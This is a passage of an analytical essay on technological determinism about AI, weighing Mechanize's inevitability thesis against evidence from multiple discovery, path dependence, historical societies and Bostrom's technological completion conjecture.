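# Technological determinism about AI: do competition and economic pressure lead most futures to the same place?

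## What the claim says and where it comes from

Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians, economists and philosophers have argued about it since Karl Marx, mostly using mills, railways and power stations as examples. Advanced AI has revived a strong form of it. Some writers now hold that machines able to do nearly all human work will come whatever anyone decides, because inventions appear once their prerequisites exist and competition forces rivals to adopt them.

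*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) is the bluntest statement of the claim. It argues that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses now, because physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the course, to a first approximation. Barnett and colleagues liken civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop from reaching the valley floor. AI is their main case. They think developers have no real choice between building agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help people do them, because full substitutes for human labour will be worth so much more that somebody is bound to build them.

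The claim narrows somewhat as the essay goes on. By the middle, the essay defends it only for technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and allows that governments may delay or regulate even those. It gives no date for full automation, which makes the forecast hard to disprove. If a critic points to a technology that people have held off for thirty years, a defender can reply that thirty years is only a delay.

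The three authors founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation. It builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks such as debugging an application and receive a grade for each attempt. AI laboratories then use those grades to train their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model comes to repeat whatever earned a reward. According to Mechanize's job advertisement *Software Engineering Intern*, its customers are the leading AI laboratories. In their founding statement of April 2025, *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) measured the market by the world's total wages, around $60 trillion a year. Besiroglu came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2022 to study where AI is heading. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor for the move.

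The people who say nobody can stop full automation make their living by hastening it. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to examine their choice of examples closely. The essay closes with an appeal for software engineers who want to accelerate the inevitable, and they would not pay engineers to do that if they thought nobody could influence when it happens.

### Four outcomes that might converge

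An outcome converges if its probability hardly changes when people's intentions change. This is a workable definition of "inevitable" because it can be tested against evidence. Many outcomes are nearly certain only because nearly everyone wants them, and those do not converge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI able to run a whole economy has a 95% chance of existing by 2100 if the major governments want it and a 90% chance if they would rather not have it. That outcome converges, but it would not if the second figure were 40%, however likely it might look today.

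The definition doesn't specify the date or whose intentions are supposed to vary. The second omission is the bigger problem, because one company's refusal to build something may have little effect, while a joint refusal by every state able to build it would change almost everything. Barnett and colleagues conflate these cases. Their thesis is about humanity, but the choice they describe, whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, is a single firm's. To extend their conclusion to humanity, they need an argument that the joint refusal will not happen.

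There is also the matter of which outcome. Four get run together:

- **Arrival:** the technology will exist somewhere.
- **Adoption:** nearly everyone will use it.
- **Social form:** the societies that use it will grow alike in their institutions and their ways of working.
- **Final values:** those societies will end up pursuing the same things for their own sake.

A person can accept any of these and reject the next. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but no steam mills followed. The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, uses this example to separate the discovery of a machine from its application, which is the gap between arrival and adoption. He also gives an example of the next gap. The Soviet Union, which called itself socialist, had much the same industrial base as the capitalist countries but disagreed with them about who should own the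 factories.

The best example of the gap between social form and values comes from Mechanize's own essay. Barnett and colleagues write that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Like Spain, it had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. They offer this as evidence of convergence, and it is decent evidence for convergence in social form. But they also mention that the two peoples practised different traditions and worshipped different gods, so solving similar problems had made their bureaucracies more alike without doing the same for their religions.

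States could likewise adopt the same AI for different ends. Two states might each hand all their industry to machines, one to spread a faith and the other to keep its citizens comfortable. An observer could not predict from the machines' arrival which purpose would win, or whether either would. Barnett and colleagues assert outright that the technology will arrive and be adopted, and they add that certain social structures must emerge at given stages of development. They do not assert that final values converge.

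### The paths that drop out

Careful determinists attach a condition to their claim. Heilbroner limited his claim that technologies develop in a fixed sequence to "those societies that are interested in originating and applying such a technology". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find a similar condition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work. Bostrom expects technology to bring humanity to a "posthuman" state if development continues and superintelligence proves feasible, both of which he considers likely but not guaranteed.

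The claim that most developed futures look alike brings in the same condition through the word "developed", which deserves some suspicion. Suppose there are a hundred possible histories from today onward. In ten of them civilisation collapses. In twenty, people decide to stop short of advanced AI and keep to that decision. The other seventy carry on, and sixty-three of those end with AI doing nearly all the work. A determinist who counts only the histories that carry on will report that 90% arrive at the same place, but a forecast of what will happen should count all hundred, which gives 63%. The 90% figure leaves out the twenty histories in which people chose otherwise, and those are the ones that bear on whether choice matters. Part of the convergence therefore comes from selecting which histories to count.

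If a society refuses a technology and its neighbours conquer it for that reason, its disappearance is real and supports determinism. But a society that refuses the technology and goes on living as it likes is a counterexample, and it should not be left out of the count because it stopped developing. We therefore need to find out why each missing society disappeared from the record.

### Marx, Ellul, Heilbroner and the bicycle

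Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern argument to Marx's remark in *The Poverty of Philosophy* that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Most scholars of Marx deny that he held such a mechanical view, though a minority defend that reading. He did make predictions in its spirit, such as that railways would dissolve the caste system in India, but caste survived after the railways were built. The American economist Thorstein Veblen extended the claim from institutions to minds. He held that working with machines changes how people think, driving out the habit of explaining events by somebody's purposes.

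A later generation described technology as a power in its own right. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, sketched their views in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", with people as its cogs. Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, roughly the rule of whatever works best, under which people do choose, but the pressure to be effective already determines what they choose. Langdon Winner described technology as autonomous. None of the three welcomed this. Swer (2023), in *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, divides technological determinism into optimistic and critical forms. Ellul's view is critical and Mechanize's is optimistic. Both hold that technology is in charge, but Ellul saw a loss of freedom, while Barnett and colleagues see cures and abundance.

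Heilbroner's 1967 article is more useful than any of these because he split the question in two and gave reasons for each half. He first asked whether technologies come in a fixed order, and he thought they do, along "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His reason was that an age can build only what its knowledge and workshops allow. James Watt and Matthew Boulton knew what a steam engine was but had great difficulty getting a piston to fit its cylinder, because the metalworking trades around them were not advanced enough. Heilbroner acknowledged that he knew of no empirical studies of the question and that his evidence fell short of proof.

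He also asked how a technology affects the society around it, and looked at work for an answer. The hand-mill suited skilled craftsmen who kept their own hours. The steam-mill needed less skilled workers, all in one building and keeping time with the machinery, and managers to watch them. He thought the machine determined that much of how society was organized, but not much more. In his view, nobody could tell whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but it would bring technicians and bureaucrats either way.

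Heilbroner then listed evidence against his own view. Labour-saving machines do not spread where labour is cheap. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but took root in neither. They succeeded in America, where they had government support, wages were high and no guild traditions stood in the way. Japan had women office workers but almost no typewriters, although engineers liked to say that the typewriter had brought women into offices. Heilbroner ended by calling himself a "soft" determinist. He also limited determinism to a particular period, saying that machines seem to make history in societies that have let technical change loose but have not yet built the means to control it. If he was right, institutions can alter how strongly technology determines history, and a finding about 1850 need not hold in a century with different institutions.

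Critics have often held him to a stricter standard than he set himself. According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, The Frailest Thing's review of Smith's collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in the book that only a law-like link between technological causes and social effects should be called determinism, and that no plausible theory of history provides one. This is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't rule out the weaker and more worrying possibility that intentions shift the odds by only a few percentage points.

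The larger reply came from sociologists known as social constructivists, who hold that people's interests, meanings and decisions settle which technologies get made and what form they take. They searched the records of particular inventions for the autonomous force that Ellul and Winner had described, and found people arguing instead. The standard example is the bicycle. Early designs competed, including the high-wheeler, riders wanted different things, and nobody at the time could have known that the low machine with two equal wheels would become the usual design.

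The bicycle example shows that the form of a machine was open for some years, which is less than some constructivists wanted it to prove. It does not show that the nineteenth century might easily have passed without any pedal-driven vehicle, and a determinist can answer that the low design won because it was safer and rode better. The word "roughly" in Mechanize's thesis allows for cases like this. Constructivists have a stronger case with AI, because it may matter enormously which form arrives. Most of what people are arguing about is a question of form, namely whether the first very capable systems will work as assistants or as independent agents.

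### Dafoe on scale

When Dafoe was a doctoral student at Cornell, a stronghold of constructivism, people already used the term "technological determinism" only about their opponents. He wanted to explain long trends, such as the growth in the energy that civilisations harness, and his department told him that the question was a mistake. He answered in 2015 with the paper *On Technological Determinism: A Typology, Scope Conditions, and a Mechanism*.

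Dafoe's typology separates several claims that had all been called technological determinism. Technological politics is the idea that people build their political aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. In a famous story, which Dafoe repeats only as an allegation, the planner Robert Moses set New York's bridges too low for buses so that Black residents without cars could not reach the beach. Technological momentum is the inertia of a system once it exists. Americans laid out their cities for cars, and now it is hard to give those cities dense, walkable centres. Winner adds a gloomier claim, that societies drift because each invention has effects no one intended or foresaw. The last category is the long-run trends that first drew Dafoe to the subject.

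These varieties have different implications for whether futures converge, which the word "determinism" tends to hide. If Moses did what the story alleges, the bridges shaped New York because of what one man intended. Momentum is a form of path dependence, in which early events keep affecting an outcome after their causes have gone, so early decisions matter much more than later ones. Someone convinced by these two ideas should expect different starting points to lead to different outcomes, and should care a lot about what AI developers do in the next few years. Unintended consequences give no reason to expect a common outcome either. Only the long-run trends suggest convergence. Dafoe leans toward them, and suspects that many claims of path dependence are overstated because the winning technology usually had lower costs or larger benefits.

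Most later writers on AI need Dafoe's point about scale. Scholars who study technology close up, through interviews and archives, nearly always conclude that individuals and ideas decided the outcome, while those who study centuries and continents nearly always conclude that something larger did. Dafoe thinks both can be right about what they are looking at. He imagines a science of waves in which some researchers study wind, others study stones thrown into the water, and an eccentric reports that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss the eccentric just because they have never seen the Moon touch the water.

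It is a nice analogy, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Moon theorist was right because gravity exists, and historical trends could not count for much until somebody found a corresponding force in history. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition, which he thinks pushes societies to adopt what technology only makes possible. He calls this theory military-economic adaptationism. Second, tides recur and historians can average over hundreds of inventions, but general-purpose machine intelligence may arrive only once. A pattern that holds across centuries can still leave a decade or two to chance and a few people's decisions, and with a technology this powerful, those decades might settle a great deal. Dafoe himself told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments much depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room, and he gave this as his reason for advising the heads of an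 AI company.

### The argument in premises

Fisher and Severini trace the AI version of the claim to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 he published the first statement that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before, was inevitable. Ten years later he named three mechanisms that he thought were enough to make it certain: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion in which machines design better machines, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Fisher and Severini call this the strong position and contrast it with Bostrom's weak position, that the outcome is only probable. They also argue that believers and sceptics disagree more because they hold different views of history than because they dispute technical facts about AI.

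The following argument for a single outcome combines ideas from Vinge, Dafoe and Mechanize. None of them asserts every step in this form.

1. A technology arrives once its prerequisites exist, whoever is looking for it, so long as research continues. Independent inventors who reach the same result count in favour. Feasible inventions that nobody made for centuries count against.
2. When a technology gives its users a large economic or military advantage, competition forces everyone else to adopt it or lose out. The cases to examine are the groups that declined, and what became of them.
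3. Rivals cannot agree to stop, or cannot keep such an agreement. Past restraint over weapons and medicine bears on this, and so does the recent conduct of AI developers. The premise may also be partly self-fulfilling, if developers race because they have heard that everyone else will.
4. AI that replaces human workers gives a larger advantage than AI that assists them, so the competition in premise 2 favours replacement.
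5. Competition continues after that, and decides which institutions and which values survive.

Therefore nearly every path that keeps developing leads to the same kind of world, whatever people intended.

Premise 1 alone supports only the conclusion that the technology will arrive. Concluding that it will be adopted also requires premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 is the first to concern the form society will take, since a society that no longer needs human labour will have to distribute income and power by some means other than wages. Any conclusion about final values depends entirely on premise 5. Someone could accept the first four premises and expect machines to run every factory on Earth without knowing what the factories will make or for whom.

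Each added premise lowers the probability that the whole argument holds. If a reader gives premise 1 an 80% chance of being true, and each later premise an 80% chance given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Those odds are generous for claims about the whole future of a civilisation.

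## Whether inventions arrive whoever seeks them

Nobody could have built a telescope before craftsmen learned to grind lenses. Every invention has prerequisites like this, and even a clever inventor will fail if one is missing. Once the last prerequisite exists and news of it has spread, anyone with the right training can take the next step. That may be hundreds of people. One of them will take it before long, and it makes little difference which. This is the dependency argument, and premise 1 rests on it. Barnett and colleagues borrow the term "tech tree" from strategy games for the diagram of which inventions unlock which. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it.

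Étienne Fortier-Dubois has tried to map the real technology tree. In the magazine Asterisk, he describes a database of over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,700 links between them. Strictly speaking, it is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree, because a technology can have several parents. Each link points from an earlier technology to a later one, so no technology can be its own ancestor. Some of the links are surprising. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of Colt's handgun for a camera that photographed Venus crossing the sun. Étienne-Jules Marey developed the idea into a "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's movie camera of 1891.

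These links record who influenced whom, but the dependency argument is about prerequisites that no inventor could have worked around. The database does not distinguish those prerequisites from lucky encounters. It is hard to believe, for example, that a world without Samuel Colt would have had no cinema.

If inventions arrive whoever seeks them, they should also appear soon after their prerequisites, but the hourglass apparently didn't. Egyptians had water clocks, which work on a similar principle, at least 3,500 years ago, and glassblowing began in the Middle East about 2,000 years ago. The earliest evidence of an hourglass that Fortier-Dubois reports is an Italian painting from 1338. People apparently had the materials and skills to make one some thirteen centuries earlier. A determinist may reply that something was still missing, perhaps a use for it. That could well be right, but if determinists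 add a missing prerequisite whenever an invention seems late, no delay can count as evidence against their view.

Barnett and colleagues also give an example of an invention that soon followed its prerequisites. From NVIDIA's revenue they infer that the world had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 only from around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Unlike in the hourglass's case, several well-funded laboratories were already looking for better language models by 2020. An invention becomes possible once its prerequisites exist, but how long it then takes to arrive depends on how many people are trying to make it.

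### Discoveries made more than once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published nearly 150 such cases of multiple discovery in 1922, and Robert Merton had 261 by 1961. Merton also noticed that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

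Merton went further and held that multiple discovery is the normal case. People who are close to a discovery often drop it when they hear that somebody else has published, so the record shows one discoverer where there would have been several. In *Convergence*, a book chapter arguing that technology follows a largely fixed course, Kelly (2010) quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard describing how he did this. It surely happens a lot. But if every discovery with a single discoverer counts as a multiple discovery that was interrupted, no number of such cases could be evidence against the theory.

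A more basic problem is that the lists show only that two people can have the same idea, as Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* Measuring how often this happens requires taking a population of discoveries and counting how many were made more than once. Clancy tentatively estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of a second inventor within ten years. One study of patent disputes that he reviewed suggests a rate of only about 0.02% a year.

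Brian Potter got a very different answer in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 historic inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and searched the history of each for rivals. In 105 cases (55%) he found more than one person or team with a workable idea, and in 72 of those (38% of the full sample) more than one had succeeded or come close. The rate of multiple efforts did not change much over the period, and neither rate differed much between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

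Importance probably explains much of the gap. Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history, and problems that everyone recognises as important attract more people. For example, several people thought about safety lamps because ordinary lamps were setting off explosions in mines. If this explanation is right, Potter's figures are a better guide to AI than the rate for minor patents, since few people doubt that a machine able to do most human work would be important.

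Some of the more dramatic statistics are also weaker evidence than they seem. Kelly cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, in which 62% thought that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. This is compatible with Clancy's 2–3%, because a scientist with thirty papers, each with a 3% chance of a rival, has a 60% chance of meeting at least one. Kelly also reports that in 70% of the patent priority disputes in one study, both sides had working models within a year of each other. But inventors only get into such disputes when their dates are close, so this could be true even if two people almost never made the same invention independently.

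The counts also depend on how alike two inventions must be to count as the same one. Potter included plausible descriptions as well as working devices. Julius Lilienfeld therefore counts as an inventor of the transistor, which he patented in 1926, although he almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of his day. Potter wasn't sure whether to class Gray's telephone as a serious development effort or only a description. He left out copying where he could detect it. For example, Thomas Hancock vulcanised rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so he would not have invented the process if Goodyear had never lived. Scientific papers raise the same difficulty. Writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a researcher who studies simultaneous discoveries concedes that some pairs of "twin" papers are more alike than others.

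The more loosely an invention is described, the more inventors fit the description. Historians have named 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, voltages and bases. Kelly concludes that the electric bulb was inevitable but that no particular design was. His best case comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear physicists apart. Six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. The physicist Spencer Weart compared the six versions and found that they differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis. Four teams treated the formula only as theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built the bomb.

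So people can arrive at the same knowledge and use it differently. "AI able to do nearly all human work" is about as loose a description as "electric light", so multiple discovery is good evidence that whether someone builds it doesn't depend on one inventor. It is much weaker evidence about which kind of AI comes first (agents or assistants, for instance), who will own it, or what goals its builders will train it to have.

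### Chance and the discoveries nobody makes

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue with several others, 1,546 cases in all, and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. According to Kelly, the counts followed a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur at random among many opportunities, such as mutations along a chromosome. Kelly takes this as evidence that discoverers are interchangeable, and therefore that the discoveries were bound to happen.

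I don't think the second step follows, and the model's mathematics gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose an average of μ people succeed in making each possible discovery over some period. The chance that exactly *k* people make a given discovery is then e^(−μ)μ^*k*/*k*!, so the chance that nobody does is e^(−μ). If μ is 1, two or more people make 26% of the possible discoveries, one person makes 37%, and 37% go unmade. If μ is 3, only 5% go unmade. Historians can estimate μ from the multiples alone, because in the model the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3. Equal numbers of triples and doubles would mean that μ is 3 and few possible discoveries went unmade. A third as many triples as doubles would mean that μ is 1 and more than a third went unmade.

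Potter's figure of 72 successful multiples among 190 inventions would fit a μ of about 0.9, which implies that about 40% of comparable inventions would go unmade in one round of searching. This estimate is crude because it treats all inventions as equally hard and Potter chose famous ones. But Kelly does not distinguish between no inventor being indispensable and inventions being made regardless. Even if no inventor is indispensable, many inventions can go unmade unless people keep looking.

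### One team withdraws, or all of them

The more teams are searching for an invention, the less one team's refusal delays it. Suppose *n* independent teams are after the same invention, and each succeeds at a constant rate *r* per year. Together they succeed at a rate *nr*, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(*nr*). With five teams at a rate of 0.1 each, the wait is 2 years on average. If one team withdraws on principle, the average wait rises to 2.5 years, a delay of six months. With twenty teams at the same rate, one withdrawal would delay the invention by about ten days on average.

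If four of the five withdraw, the remaining one will need 10 years on average. If the fifth also withdraws, the invention never comes, so the fifth refusal matters far more than the first. An engineer who thinks someone else will build it anyway may be right if she alone refuses, but not if all five refuse together.

The formula also assumes equal teams, which is unrealistic. If one leader has a rate of 0.3 a year and four followers have 0.05 each, the expected wait is still 2 years, but it rises to 5 if the leader withdraws. The wait is even longer if the followers mostly copy the leader, as Hancock copied Goodyear, because their rates also fall when the leader leaves.

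The more serious assumption is that the attempts are independent. Five laboratories that buy their chips from the same supplier or raise money from the same investors are not. If the supplier halves its deliveries and each team's rate falls by half, the expected wait doubles for all of them, which no single laboratory could cause by quitting. Barnett and colleagues could date the arrival of enough computing power for GPT-4 from the revenue of one company. That helps their argument about prerequisites, but it also means that this prerequisite had a bottleneck. An invention that many teams are seeking can still depend on a few decisions further up the supply chain.

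### Societies that developed apart

Modern inventors read the same journals and buy the same instruments, so it isn't very surprising that they have the same ideas. Societies that had no contact are a better test. In Barnett and colleagues' comparison of Spain and the Aztecs, both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out their cities in rectangular grids around plazas, used a zero, and put up monumental stone buildings. The essay adds that civilisations far apart in space and time independently developed metallurgy, writing, bureaucratic states and the wheel.

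The wheel is a poor example of an invention that arrives whoever seeks it. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a textbook chapter, notes that the societies of Mesoamerica and the Andes did not use wheeled transport before 1492. Another edition notes that Mesoamerica had no large animals like horses or oxen. A determinist can answer that a cart is much less useful with nothing to pull it, so the Aztecs faced a different problem and reached a different answer. But then the claim is only that similar problems lead to similar solutions, and we have to show that the problems were similar before we can use it.

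Agriculture is much better evidence. According to Kelly, the current consensus is that people invented it six times, and wheat, rice and maize farming each began in a separate place. Blowguns appeared in both the Americas and the islands of Southeast Asia, with poisoned darts and the same peculiar shooting stance.

Kelly also attempted a statistical test. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared in each of three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 with the Americas included, where 1 would mean identical sequences. Some of this order is technically necessary, since nobody can make textiles without thread, but Kelly says nobody knows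 why metalworking always comes after pottery.

These correlations are impressive, but they overstate the case for inevitability. Troeng's catalogue includes an innovation only if it appeared in all three regions, so it omits anything invented in only one. People may also have carried some of the 53 innovations between the regions of the Old World, which were connected by land, and the first Americans could have brought others with them. The correlations show that shared inventions tend to come in a similar order, but they don't measure how much of each society's technology was shared.

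Matthijs Maas has been collecting the inventions and societies that such catalogues leave out. Cahokia, a large Native American centre near the Mississippi, developed a complex, dominant and hierarchical society without writing. Navigators in the Marshall Islands made sea charts out of sticks. The Indus Valley civilisation had cities, trade, monuments and a script, but seems to have been far more egalitarian than the early states of its time. The last example contradicts Barnett and colleagues' claim that certain social structures must emerge at given stages of development.

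In *No True Scotland*, Maas considers how determinists deal with such cases. They usually say that the society wasn't a real technological civilisation. He examines five standards people use to judge this: recognisable trappings such as monuments and armies, lasting art, the welfare of the people, resilience against rivals, and contribution to the industrial revolution. His objection to the first is the most damaging. If a society must have a bureaucracy and monumental stone to count as a civilisation, then all civilisations converge on them by definition. The standard of lasting art favours people who built in stone. The Kushan built wooden towers at Peshawar in the second century that dwarfed almost anything in Rome, but fire destroyed them completely.

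Maas rightly takes the industrial revolution more seriously. Heilbroner thought that technology follows a more predictable path under capitalism than it did in ancient China or Rome. If he was right, we can learn little about AI companies from Cahokia. Maas replies that historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. If the cause was cheap coal, only mining technology and geography matter, but if it was a habit of improving things, earlier choices between technologies may not have mattered much. Until someone settles this, he would count every complex society as evidence and then argue about how much weight each deserves.

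His rule is fair, and it makes the strong claim about social structures hard to defend. It is a weaker objection to the claim that inventions arrive whoever seeks them. Cahokia's people managed without writing, but several other societies invented it independently, so a world with enough separate societies would still have got writing.

### Replaying the tape

In 1989 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some early point, erasing everything after it, and letting it run again. He thought that any replay would take evolution down "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Barnett and colleagues offer the eye as a counterexample. Vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus evolved camera-like eyes separately, and both have a cornea, a spherical lens, an iris and a retina.

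Both can be right, because they are about different things. Light behaves the same way everywhere and there are few good ways to focus it, so animals that need sharp vision tend to evolve a lens. But nothing in optics made it necessary for octopuses to evolve, and only one lineage of animals with good eyes went on to build telescopes. The fact that organisms evolve similar parts does not imply that the history of life must follow the same course. Likewise, the fact that civilisations invent similar machines does not imply that their histories must be similar.

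Economists study the technological version of Gould's question under the name "path dependence." W. Brian Arthur's model from the 1980s shows how small accidents can permanently decide which technology wins. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, because its makers gain experience and others produce parts and training for it.

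Suppose a customer who prefers technology A gets a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, a customer who prefers B gets the reverse, and every earlier user of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. At first everyone buys what they prefer, and the lead moves up and down like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. If A happens to get five customers ahead, its lead is worth an extra 2.5. Even a customer who prefers B then chooses A, because 8 plus 2.5 is more than 10, and so does everyone after that. One technology gets five ahead after only 25 customers on average, so a few early purchases determine what millions of later customers buy. If the technologies did not improve with use, they would keep sharing the market about equally.

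Arthur also showed that the winning technology can be the worse one in the long run, if the loser would have improved more with the same number of users. But determinists can point out that in his model, a technology wins every time if every customer starts out preferring it by a wide margin. Accidents decide the outcome only where the rivals are close, where customers want different things, or where nobody can yet tell which technology has more room to improve.

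The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that its layout won because it suited early typewriters, whose type bars tended to jam. Typists then learned it, offices bought the machines that typists knew, and the layout stayed after jamming was no longer a problem. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposedly much faster, and US Navy trials supported the claim, but hardly anyone switched. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied to David in 1990 that the Navy trials were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. A government experiment in 1956 had found no case for retraining typists. In their view the market hadn't failed, because no other keyboard was clearly better.

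I think Liebowitz and Margolis made the stronger case about typing speed. David could answer that path dependence doesn't require a mistake. His paper *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* links the idea to non-ergodicity, the property of a process that never loses the effects of its early history. A keyboard layout can be contingent and still be perfectly good. But QWERTY then proves little about convergence, since a world with another layout would look almost exactly like ours.

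Nuclear reactors are a weightier example. According to Athenarium's *Bandwagon jumping*, the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, served as the prototype for the pressurised water reactor in the 1950s. When electricity companies wanted reactors, engineers already had experience with this type, which uses ordinary water as its coolant. The rival high-temperature gas-cooled reactor had not yet reached full scale and would have needed at least twelve more years. Buyers chose sensibly given what was on offer, but the physicist Freeman Dyson complained that by choosing so soon the industry "deprived itself of alternative technologies". In Arthur's terms, the early customer was the Navy, which needed a submarine engine and so had different requirements from a power company.

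The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in 2020 for research ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software, whatever their merits. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the central ideas decades before they had machines that could run large networks efficiently. Graphics processors, the chips that finally made this practical, were designed for video games. Chip makers have since built hardware around the operations that neural networks use, which makes it harder for other approaches to compete.

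Maas rightly notes that this early hardware lottery was not really a permanent lock-in. Neural networks were passed over for decades and then became dominant, as a determinist would predict. But demand for computer games helped decide when that happened, and a twenty-year delay can change which governments and companies are able to use a technology. It is harder to say whether today's specialised chips are shutting out something better, because nobody can compare the present approach with one that was never funded.

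Dafoe doubted claims of path dependence because the winning technology usually had lower costs or larger benefits. But Arthur's model predicts this too. A technology that gets ahead by luck becomes cheaper because it is ahead, so when a historian later compares costs, the winner will look better even if it wasn't better at the start. A proper test would compare the two technologies after equal investment, but historians can seldom make that comparison. Dafoe's doubt fits the keyboard well, but I am more hesitant to apply it to reactors.

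### Clancy's middle position

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a position between Gould and the determinists. The first part of his argument favours Gould. New technologies often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and over 75 million sets of five. Inventors have tried only a small share of the possible combinations, somewhat haphazardly. A few of the options they find take an early lead, often for accidental reasons, and then keep attracting the money and talent that would have developed the others.

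He then gives reasons to limit this argument. Most combinations may be useless, which would leave a much smaller set that matters. Nature has a limited set of universal regularities, and researchers can probably discover them by many routes. A society that took up magnets before batteries, for example, could still discover electromagnetism. Human inventors, unlike evolution, can also look ahead. An engineer can see that a design won't work and skip it, whereas evolution has to produce the animal before selection can eliminate it.

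Clancy concludes that path dependence is strong but limited. Policy can probably change the timing, sequence and details of technologies a lot, but the major paradigms will tend to turn up eventually in some form. This seems about right to me on the evidence so far, but "details" covers a great deal. Whether an AI system obeys its owner, its user or nobody would be a detail of machine intelligence, just as the choice between reactor designs is a detail of nuclear power.

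### What Bostrom's "if" carries

The most careful version of premise 1 is Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ..." will be obtained. He counts a technology as possible if physical laws and material constraints allow it.

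The conjecture is about capabilities, such as being able to fly, not particular machines, so QWERTY and the reactors are not counterexamples. It is also compatible with research funding bringing some capabilities forward and leaving others until later. Bostrom argues that if science in general keeps advancing, a neglected capability will eventually become achievable by some indirect route, or so easy that even a tiny effort will produce it. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* paraphrases him as predicting all technological capabilities that physics allows. This omits his words "important basic" and makes an already bold claim much harder to defend.

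Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false even if its condition is met. Some capability might be possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continued in other fields. The second is the one that matters for AI, because it describes a world that continues scientific research without developing one particular technology.

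The conjecture depends heavily on its condition that effort does not "effectively" cease. If teams keep succeeding at any constant rate, however low, the invention is certain to come eventually, and the conjecture looks almost trivial. But suppose the combined rate starts at 0.1 a year and halves every decade, as interest fades or restrictions tighten. Research never stops, but the yearly rates add up to only about 1.44 over all future time, and the chance that nobody ever succeeds is e^(−1.44), or about 24%. If we count such effort as having effectively ceased, the conjecture doesn't apply. If we don't, the conjecture depends on the task getting easier faster than the effort shrinks. That is plausible for AI while computing keeps getting cheaper, but it is an empirical claim that could turn out false.

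The conjecture also doesn't specify when a capability will arrive. It would be true whether that happened in 2030 or 3030, so it is a poor guide to decisions this decade. Bostrom states that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all.

The condition could fail through extinction, a collapse from which science never recovers, or a decision to stop research. In a shorter essay with the same title, Bostrom observes that when one country adopted policies that halted its growth, development continued elsewhere until other countries could invade it or force it to reform. He contrasts this with a singleton, his term for a world order with a single independent agent at the highest level. A singleton could stop without being punished, because it would have no outside competitor. Whether research continues therefore depends largely on whether rivals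 exist and what they can do to a society that falls behind.

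## How competition forces adoption

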